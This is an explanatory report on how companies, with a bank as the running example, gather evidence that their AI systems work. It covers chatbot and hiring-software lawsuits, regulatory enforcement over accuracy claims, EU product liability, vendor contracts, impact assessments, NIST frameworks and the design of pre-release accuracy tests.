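Bank regulators are the clearest, in their guidance, that they expect deployers to run their own tests, while the binding rules mostly prescribe a result and let the firm choose how to reach it. Under either, a firm remains responsible even if it can show that the vendor promised a good product.

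A bank can reasonably accept a vendor's evidence on general matters, such as security, if it can examine the methods. A vendor with 500 customers can test once what 500 banks would otherwise test separately, and it can see parts of the system that they cannot. But its results may not apply to a particular bank. A system that reads American payslips correctly 99% of the time may do much worse on German ones, and the vendor has probably never tested it on the bank's lending policy. The bank should run its own tests on its own applications, which nobody else can do.

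Small banks may lack the staff for this. Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) explains that US regulators have traditionally made each bank responsible for overseeing its suppliers. The OCC's questions to small banks in November 2025 suggested that regulation of important technology suppliers could become more direct. In September 2026, the agencies proposed new guidance on managing suppliers, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Direct supervision of a supplier could spare a small bank some duplicate work, but the supervisor would still not know whether the assistant reads that bank's payslips correctly.

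## Court rulings, enforcement actions and liability

Courts and enforcement agencies examine a particular company after something has gone wrong, so their cases show what evidence the company was asked for about an AI system and whether it had that evidence. These cases cover a small and unrepresentative share of failures. A customer who pays a wrong fee, or an applicant who never hears back, usually doesn't know that software was at fault, so never complains. Most disputes either end in a settlement, normally without an admission, or are still at a stage where the judge must assume that the plaintiff's account is true. Several of the best-known cases concern older software, not generative AI.

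### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to refund the difference.

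In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers also found that customers had no reason to know that one page was accurate and another was not, and did not have to check one against the other.

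The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, C$812.02 in total. (It seems to have added up the two tickets C$10 too low.)

Moffatt won with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, without hearing about any tests. The standard was reasonable care, not perfection, so a bank that had tested its chatbot on several hundred fee questions could at least argue that it had been careful. The case leaves open whether that argument, or a warning that the chatbot may make mistakes, would succeed. The decision also has limited authority because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court.

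#### Later chatbot rulings in Germany and China

In September 2025, a regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own, though the order was only interim.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the company in a chatbot case that became public in January 2026. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was mistaken. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise by itself and that the company had not adopted the promise. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care by warning users about errors and using recognised methods to reduce them, and that the user had not proved a loss.

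The difference between Moffatt and the Hangzhou case is easier to explain by the facts than by national attitudes to AI. Air Canada's chatbot gave advice about the airline's own fares to a customer who was about to buy a ticket. The Hangzhou company ran a general chatbot and had no special knowledge of university campuses. A bank whose chatbot misstates the bank's fees is in much the same position as Air Canada.

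### When a software vendor counts as an employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use recruitment software from Workday. All of them rejected him, in one case at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers make the decisions.

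US discrimination law defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether a person or a program performs the function. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not an agent, because the employer alone decides whom to hire.

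The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know. If vendors could not be liable as agents, it seems that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Under the ruling, employers still cannot escape responsibility by handing hiring to someone else.

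Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. The disparate impact claims, which require no proof of intent, went ahead. Several rulings followed:

- In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let applicants aged forty and over join the age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. More than 15,000 have joined.
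- In March 2026, the court held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken the opposite view, so a higher court may yet reverse this.
- In June 2026, it allowed claims under California law. According to Maatman and colleagues, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the court held that Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too.
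- In July 2026, it refused Workday an immediate appeal, as Law360 reported.

The plaintiffs asked in September to turn the case into a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

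#### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data that would answer that question. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given it to a regulator. Mentioning the bias testing in a public fact sheet did not oblige Workday to disclose the results.

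Workday also did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that a further ruling in July confirmed this because the data sits in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely.

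Workday now argues that the plaintiffs lack proof. It says their expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail everywhere. The useful comparison is whether the gap in failure rates between older and younger applicants is wider where the feature is on.

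Mobley's record of rejections doesn't prove discrimination either. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or roughly one offer for every thirteen applications. If each application independently had that chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. But some people apply for jobs where offers are much rarer, and among so many applicants, quite a few would have such a streak without any discrimination.

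Better evidence can take little effort to collect. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant had reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. A bank can find this kind of problem before an applicant does by running the same test on its ranking tool.

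Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. California's employment rules allow a company to use such tests in its defense, but it generally cannot do so while keeping them confidential. The bank could run routine tests that it is willing to show and ask its lawyers for a separate analysis. It should also record which of the tool's features it switched on and which criteria it set, since the court distinguishes the vendor's AI from screening rules that the employer chose.

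### Applicant scores as credit reports

A suit against another recruitment vendor does not depend on proving discrimination. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in California. They allege that, without applicants' knowledge, the company gathers information about them, scores them from zero to five on how well they match a job and passes the result to employers. They argue that this makes the score a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, much like a report from a credit agency. Eightfold replies that it uses only information that applicants submit or its customers provide. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) lists the suit among those testing new theories of liability.

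The plaintiffs' case depends on where the vendor gets its data and what it does with it, so they don't need to show that the score is biased or wrong. If they win, employers that use such scores would have to tell applicants about the report in a separate document, get their written permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, so a bank that ignored these duties for 600 applicants could owe $60,000 to $600,000 even if nobody proved a loss. The theory is untested, and it would be harder to apply to a score based only on the CV an applicant sent to the employer than to one that draws on outside data.

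### Algorithms in health coverage decisions

Families of patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. They allege that the company stopped paying when the predicted stay ended, against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the program helps plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed because UnitedHealth had told patients in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A company's description of its process can create a duty to follow it.

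The plaintiffs also allege that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would be good evidence of mistakes in those 180 cases, but weak evidence about the 99,800 denials that patients didn't appeal, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

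In a similar suit against Cigna, the important evidence was how long doctors spent on each case. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna disputes that account and says that the software speeds up payment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the case continue. If a bank's system records when loan officers open and approve each file, those logs could support or refute its claim of human review.

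### Enforcement over accuracy claims and missing tests

Public authorities can often act before anyone proves an injury, because misleading customers about a product is itself unlawful.

Pieces Technologies of Dallas sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate, and settled with Pieces in September 2024 without a fine. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Such a rate is very hard to demonstrate, because medically trained people would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to have 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A buyer should ask how many summaries the company checked and what it counted as severe.

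The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The company had built the detector mainly with academic writing, so it was less accurate on the blogs and web pages that customers wanted to check. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle a complaint that it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed like a human lawyer.

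The drugstore chain Rite Aid deployed facial recognition software, bought from a vendor, to identify suspected shoplifters. In 2023, the FTC alleged that the company had neither tested the software's accuracy nor tracked false matches. In one instance, the system produced over 900 alerts for a single person in five days, at more than 130 stores across the country. Anyone who looked at those alerts would have seen that most were wrong. The vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, which gave Rite Aid even more reason to run its own tests.

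Two other cases concern scores used to reject applicants. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million after Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers sued. They argued that the score counted credit history but did not account for vouchers, which pay much of the rent. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations paid Massachusetts $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its lending model for unfair results and had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state could find that variable in a list of the model's inputs, but such a list would be of little help in examining a language model that reads whole applications.

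| Settlement | Testing it requires | Records and disclosures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Before any new biometric system and at least yearly afterwards (after a five-year ban on facial recognition) | Written assessments; notice to people the system flags; a complaints process |
| Pieces | The method behind any advertised accuracy figure, or an independent auditor's confirmation | Known limitations, possible misuse and types of training data, for customers |
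| SafeRent | Independent validation before it scores voucher holders again | None comparable |
| Workado | Reliable evidence for any claim about accuracy | The evidence itself; notice to customers; regular compliance reports |
| Earnest | Regular tests of lending models for unfair disparities | A list of models, written policies, reports to the attorney general |

These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them and may not last. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews, because it no longer considered the complaint sound and thought the order burdened innovation. Mills mentions a June 2026 federal memo that argues against enforcing disparate impact rules at all. As a result, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs may bring a larger share of the American cases.

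Italy's competition authority closed an investigation of the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek in January 2026, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false output. A warning is a weaker remedy than any of the testing duties in the table because it does not lower the error rate.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Free open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially.

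The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone, so claims over a wrong fee, a refused loan or an unfair ranking fall under other laws. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when they involved AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

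Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a harmful reply to a customer in severe distress about debts, and the customer suffers psychological injury. The customer could try to sue any of several companies. The vendor can be liable as the chatbot's manufacturer, and the company that trained the language model can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The bank also counts as a manufacturer if it markets the chatbot as its own product under its own name, or if it substantially modifies the chatbot outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative can be liable too.

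The customer would normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is nearly impossible without access to the system. The directive helps in two ways. Once the customer has presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
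- the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

If the technology is so complex that a defect or causal link is still excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume whichever of these the customer shows to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A company without test records could hardly do so, which partly offsets the incentive not to look for problems. The manufacturer is also responsible for defects caused by its later updates, so it cannot defend itself by showing only that the version it originally sold was not defective.

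Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a defendant could argue that a chatbot's harmful reply was merely information, like a sentence in a book. The customer would answer that the defect was in the software, which produced the reply and failed to direct a distressed person to help. The customer's argument seems better, but courts will have to settle the point.

### How contracts divide the loss

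The bank's contract with its vendor determines which of them bears the cost after the bank has paid a customer, but it doesn't bind the customer, who never signed it. Standard software contracts usually cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees for the past twelve months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Many AI suppliers also disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of outputs. Their indemnities, or promises to cover business customers' legal costs, typically apply to copyright claims and seldom to wrong answers.

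Suppose the bank pays €200,000 a year for its chatbot, which wrongly promises 50,000 customers a refund of €30 each. Honouring the promise would cost the bank €1.5 million. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, the bank can recover at most €200,000, and possibly nothing if the contract disclaims accuracy. A higher cap would help only if the vendor could pay. The vendor's own contract with the model company probably has a cap as well, so the vendor may be unable to pass the loss on.

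Some laws override contract clauses about liability, as Colorado's new act mostly does for discrimination. The Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. A manufacturer may still recover money from a component supplier, although it can waive that right if the supplier is a small software firm.

Contracts also determine who has the evidence. Workday's standard agreement gives customers ownership of their content, and CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that this is why the court found that Workday did not control the applicant data. An employer that signs such a contract should expect plaintiffs to ask it for the data, even in a suit against the vendor alone. The bank should therefore negotiate for notice of model changes, help with legal claims, and access to logs, version histories and test results. A vendor that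 refuses to raise its liability cap may still agree to these terms, because they cost it much less.

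## Self-assessments and surveys of companies

Many AI systems have never been the subject of a lawsuit or enforcement case. Most of the information about them comes from the companies that make or use them, in impact assessments, vendor documents and survey answers. These companies know their systems better than an outsider could, but they also have reasons to describe them favourably.

An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may harm and what the company will do about it, completed before the company uses the system. EU and California law require one for some systems, but companies that do one voluntarily follow much the same method.

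### How the bank assesses its loan assistant

The bank first describes the assistant's purpose specifically enough to assess. For example, it could say that the assistant reads payslips and debt records for household loans of up to €25,000 and recommends approval, refusal or referral to a loan officer, who decides. "Supports lending" would be too vague. The bank should also explain why it wants to use a language model. One criterion that Kim and colleagues propose is evidence that the AI system outperforms the status quo and other alternatives, which here means the bank's old scorecard.

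The next part of the assessment covers the people affected. A refusal affects applicants and their families, and the assistant changes the loan officers' work. The bank should talk to some of these people before it launches the system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for federal agencies, covers when consultations took place, whether they revealed concerns and how the agency will deal with the feedback. A debt advice charity might tell the bank, for example, that people with two part-time jobs often struggle to prove their income.

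The bank then lists what could go wrong for each group, such as an unjustified refusal, an unaffordable loan, a long delay or a leak of personal data. For each harm, it estimates the likelihood and severity, chooses measures to reduce them, and estimates the risk that remains. Someone with authority over lending then decides whether to accept that risk. The bank may have to repeat these steps, because a measure can cause a new harm. An extra income check, for instance, delays decisions for the people it is supposed to protect.

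The table shows two ways to record the same harm, with invented figures.

| Step | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Possible inaccuracy or bias" | The assistant overlooks one of two incomes and recommends refusing someone who could repay |
| Likelihood | "Low" | 5 cases in a test on 200 past applications from people with two jobs (2.5%). With 3,000 such applications a year, about 75 people |
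| Measures | "A human reviews every decision" | The software flags payslips from two employers, and an officer enters both incomes by hand |
| Remaining risk | "Acceptable" | 1 case in a repeat test on 200 other applications, or about 15 people a year |
| Sign-off | "Approved by the AI committee" | The head of lending accepts the risk for six months and orders a new test after any model change |

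Everything in the weak entry may be true, but it would fit almost any lending system, and nobody could prove it wrong. A colleague or a regulator can check the figures in the strong entry and see its limits. The head of lending should know before signing that if the true error rate after the new measure were 2%, or 60 people a year, a test on 200 applications would still find no more than one error about 9% of the time.

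GCcollab's *Complete the review checklist*, written for reviewers of Canadian assessments, includes the question "Does the documentation support the responses?" The weak entry has no documentation to check.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal agencies must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions. The total score from their answers places the system at one of four impact levels, which determine what else the agency has to do. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool used in employment insurance show an impact score of 30, which put the tool at level 1, the lowest. At that level, the agency did not need peer review or public notice and could let the system make decisions without direct human involvement, but it had to publish a general explanation of common decision results.

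Experts must review any project at level 2 or above, and the agency must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live (Government of Canada, 2025). Reviewers also check whether the agency's answers match the level it reported. But an agency that understates the risks enough to land at level 1 needs no peer review, so this check may miss the cases where it is most needed.

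Agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of which concerned the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Officials who oversee the process told the organisation that IT departments had often run the early assessments, and suggested that quality improves when legal and subject experts take part. The bank should therefore involve people from lending and complaints as well as its IT staff.

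### What completed assessments leave out

Researchers have mostly examined the assessments of public bodies, because companies seldom publish theirs. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), for example, looks at one completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The assessment begins with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, that leave no room to elaborate. It describes training data only by general type and contains little about why the tool might cause harm. A bank that completed an assessment this way would record that refusing a loan has serious consequences, but not that its assistant overlooks applicants' second incomes.

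*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the immigration department's assessment of software that sorts visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants still had to piece together how the department decides from one another's experiences. They also described waiting and uncertainty as serious burdens, which the assessment did not adequately capture. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and they may have blamed software for delays that had other causes. But a few credible accounts are enough to show that a harm should be listed in the assessment.

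Online self-assessment tools also vary widely. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) tested eight questionnaires, meant to help companies determine what the act requires of them, on six scenarios. The 48 reports ranged from a brief classification to long documents with many sections, and some covered one aspect of compliance at length but gave too little help with others. The bank could use such a tool to find questions it had overlooked, but should check the answers against the act.

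Public registers of AI systems have similar gaps:

- A German government register has fields for data protection impact assessments. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) found these fields empty for every system it analysed, with no public explanation. The assessments may exist, but an outsider cannot tell.
- Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register. They found that the register obscures how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results.

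Published audits and assessments may also be unrepresentative. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts fewer than twenty across the Global South. One still-unpublished audit found that a model for predicting risks to children in practice detected poverty.

No study appears to have shown that organisations that complete impact assessments cause fewer harms. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) notes that few designers of templates publish evaluations of them, so there is little evidence that the templates work. It cites experiments in which students played roles in an organisation and used one of three templates. The choice of template influenced which risks they perceived and whom they held responsible, but these results do not show that a better template reduces harm. A comparison of real companies would be hard to interpret, because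 a company that writes careful assessments probably tests its systems carefully as well.

### The NIST framework

Many American companies organise this work around a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions, which the bank could apply to the loan assistant as follows:

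- Govern: decide who is responsible for the assistant, who can stop it and what training loan officers need. This function applies to all of the bank's AI systems at every stage.
- Map: describe the purpose, the setting and the people affected.
- Measure: test for the risks found, for example by counting overlooked incomes.
- Manage: decide which risks to tackle first, act on them and prepare for failures.

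An impact assessment covers much of the "map" function in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and some of the other functions. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the profile helps organizations identify the technology's particular risks and choose actions to manage them. The twelve risks it covers include "confabulation", in which a model confidently states something false, and the difficulty of tracing problems to components from other suppliers.

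The NIST framework sets no pass mark. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, because the acceptable level depends on the use. Misreading one document in a hundred may be tolerable in software that sorts marketing mail but not in software that helps refuse loans. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim to follow the framework even if its product makes many mistakes, so a bank should ask the vendor what it measured and what it did about the results.

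NIST is now replacing the framework. The White House told NIST in a July 2025 plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new name leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Removing the references to diversity also does not change the bank's duties under discrimination law.

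Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026, gives a legal defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as intentional discrimination, so the defence would rarely help a bank whose ranking tool accidentally disadvantages older applicants. Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, contained a similar defence.

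### What vendors provide

A company that buys an AI system usually receives some product documentation and can read what the developer of the underlying model has published about it. These documents are much more useful for general questions than for questions about a particular use.

| Document | Usual content | What the bank would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation ("model card") | Intended uses, general description of training data, benchmark scores | How well the model reads payslips from the countries where the bank lends |
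| System card, a longer report on a released model | Safety tests, known weaknesses, safeguards | How the vendor's own instructions and filters change the model's behaviour |
| Vendor's test summary | Accuracy of the finished product on sample documents | Who chose the samples, which version the vendor tested, and whether errors fall more heavily on some groups |

The reports that developers publish with their models often omit social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) checked 186 of these reports for seven kinds of social impact, including bias and privacy. Each kind was missing from at least half of the reports, and one was missing from 92%. The average report covered 2.3 of the seven. A developer may have run tests that it did not publish, so a company that deploys the model should ask before assuming that no results exist.

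Vendors sometimes fill these gaps by citing the reputation of the model they rent. Dave Garland, an investor in property technology, objects to this in Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, a 2026 article based on interviews about how companies deploy AI. He compares it to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable, even though the seller has fitted a faulty steering wheel. The loan assistant also depends on parts other than the model, such as the software that extracts income from payslips, which the model company's system card does not cover.

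### Interviews with deployers

The article quotes four people by name. Garland runs the investment arm of the US National Association of Realtors. Girish Nadkarni is chief AI officer at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. Steve Abbott handles government affairs at Gusto, a payroll and personnel platform for small businesses. Rumman Chowdhury leads Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. Fathom is a non-profit funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, but the article argues for shared standards and independent verification, so Fathom is not a neutral observer.

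Mount Sinai monitors clinical AI tools by having a language model grade their outputs, requiring human sign-off and measuring error rates. Nadkarni thinks using outside auditors for every AI tool is unworkable, but considers it nearly standard for high-risk decisions. At Gusto, policy experts, lawyers and AI monitoring tools track changes in the law, and people then check the guidance that customer-facing tools rely on. When vendors claim independent validation, Garland asks, "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?"

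Fathom concludes that even careful deployers are building their controls largely from scratch. Similarly, Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* (2026), an account of a May event with leaders from four organisations, reports that companies check vendors and monitor live systems but have no shared way to prove to outsiders that they do it well.

These accounts are useful for learning how careful companies work and where they get stuck, but they can't show how common such care is. Companies that agree to be named in an article about AI assurance have probably thought about the subject more than most, and a company that puts a chatbot online without testing it has little reason to volunteer.

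### What company surveys measure

Surveys could provide representative figures, but published ones often do not, because of who answers them and because their questions combine different situations. In a 2026 survey of US health care executives by the consultancy Deloitte, 61% said they were already building and implementing projects with AI agents or had secured budgets for them. A hospital that has only set money aside therefore counts the same as one whose agents already handle patients' requests. The figure also measures only adoption, and a hospital can adopt agents quickly without controlling them well. Deloitte sells advice on such projects, which is another reason to check the wording before relying on the percentage.

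IBM's 2025 report on data breaches addresses governance more directly. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations for the report and found that 63% either had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. All 600 had suffered a breach, so the figure may not hold for companies in general. It also combines companies that are doing nothing with those about to finish a policy. IBM sells security and AI governance products.

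Neither figure measures the share of deployers that have properly checked a system. A better survey would draw companies at random and ask about one particular system: whether the company tested it on its own cases in the past year, how many cases it used, and what it changed afterwards. It would also ask at least some respondents to show their results, because an executive may believe that a policy is in force when the loan officers have never heard of it.

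### What compliance costs

In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the Act's requirements and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It estimated that human oversight would cost the company using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use.

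The last figure looks low for the bank. If loan officers spend five extra minutes on each of 20,000 applications, at €40 an hour, oversight costs about €67,000 a year. Five minutes is not much time to read payslips, a credit report and the recommendation. The Commission also made its estimates before companies widely used generative AI and before Parliament and the member states had agreed on the law's final text. The estimates are therefore a poor basis for a company's budget, though they are a reasonable guide to what lawmakers expected.

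Writing the assessment may cost much less than doing the checks it leads to, so a company under pressure has a reason to write the document and skip the checks.

### Paperwork or a useful record

This is why critics see self-assessment as paperwork. Das and colleagues warn that documents like Canada's AI register can turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise", in which people can see that a system exists but have no way to challenge it. Self-assessment also meets resistance inside companies. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes staff who regard responsible AI ("RAI") as somebody else's concern and ignore the many templates available.

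Defenders reply that a good assessment forces a company to make decisions it might otherwise avoid. To complete the strong entry about overlooked incomes, the bank had to run a test, change its procedure and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. The bank also created a record of the care it took, which Air Canada could not produce for its chatbot. The OCC lists documentation and auditability among the topics for its bank examiners, who could compare such an assessment with how the bank uses the assistant.

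But the same record can be used against the company, so it may prefer words like "low" and "acceptable" to a figure like 75 people a year. A rule that requires an assessment but doesn't require it to include evidence does little to discourage this.

Self-assessments can do what their defenders claim, but the critics are probably right about many of the ones companies write. A board or regulator can judge a company's assessments by checking whether they changed its projects. If a bank has assessed forty AI systems and never delayed a launch, changed a procedure or dropped a system as a result, the assessments are weak evidence that anyone was looking for problems.

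## Tests of accuracy, consistency and security before release

The strongest entry in the bank's impact assessment came from a test in which the loan assistant overlooked a second income in 5 of 200 applications. The bank needs the same kind of evidence about the chatbot before customers use it. Questions about fees are a good place to start because the bank sets its own fees and can decide what counts as a correct answer.

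### Building a test of the chatbot

The bank first has to decide what to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define this precisely before they run any tests and to state what the test leaves out. For example, the bank could measure whether customers who ask about a fee get an answer they can safely act on. Measuring "chatbot quality" would be less precise because it would mix accuracy with politeness and speed.

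Next, the bank writes down the correct answers. Suppose it charges 2% for a cash withdrawal in Japan, with a minimum of €3, and premium customers pay nothing. For a withdrawal of €100, "€2" is wrong because the minimum applies. An answer that gives €3 but omits the premium exemption is harder to classify, so the bank needs a rule for such cases before anyone sees the chatbot's answers. If the bank's documents don't answer a question, such as what the owner of the Japanese cash machine will charge, the chatbot should tell the customer that the bank doesn't know.

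Two employees should write the reference answers separately and compare them, because answer keys contain mistakes too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found 16 faulty reference answers.

The test questions should come from real customers. Before launch, the bank has no chatbot conversations to use, but it can take a random sample of recent emails and call transcripts, remove personal details and keep the spelling mistakes. People may write differently to a chatbot than to a person, so a small trial with volunteers would also be useful.

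A random sample can miss rare questions, and some of those are expensive to get wrong. If one question in 1,000 concerns the charge for repaying a mortgage early, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. The bank should therefore add extra questions on rare, costly topics and report those results separately. Suppose the chatbot gets 5 of 500 common questions wrong (1%) and 10 of 100 rare ones (10%). If rare topics make up 2% of what customers ask, the overall error rate is about 1.2%. Pooling the two sets of questions without weighting them would give 2.5%. But a manager who sees only the 1.2% won't learn that the chatbot gets one in ten questions on the rare topics wrong.

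The bank should also check whether the chatbot's answers come from the fee schedule or from the model's training data, which may include last year's fees from the bank's website. Testers can put an invented fee of €7.35 in a test copy of the schedule and ask the chatbot what the fee is.

#### Counting errors by severity

An ordinary accuracy score treats all failures as equal. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by Princeton researchers to NIST, objects that such a score cannot separate a mostly safe system from one whose rare failures do irreversible harm. The bank could set a different limit for each kind of error:

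| Severity | Example | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Right fee, confusing wording | 5% of answers |
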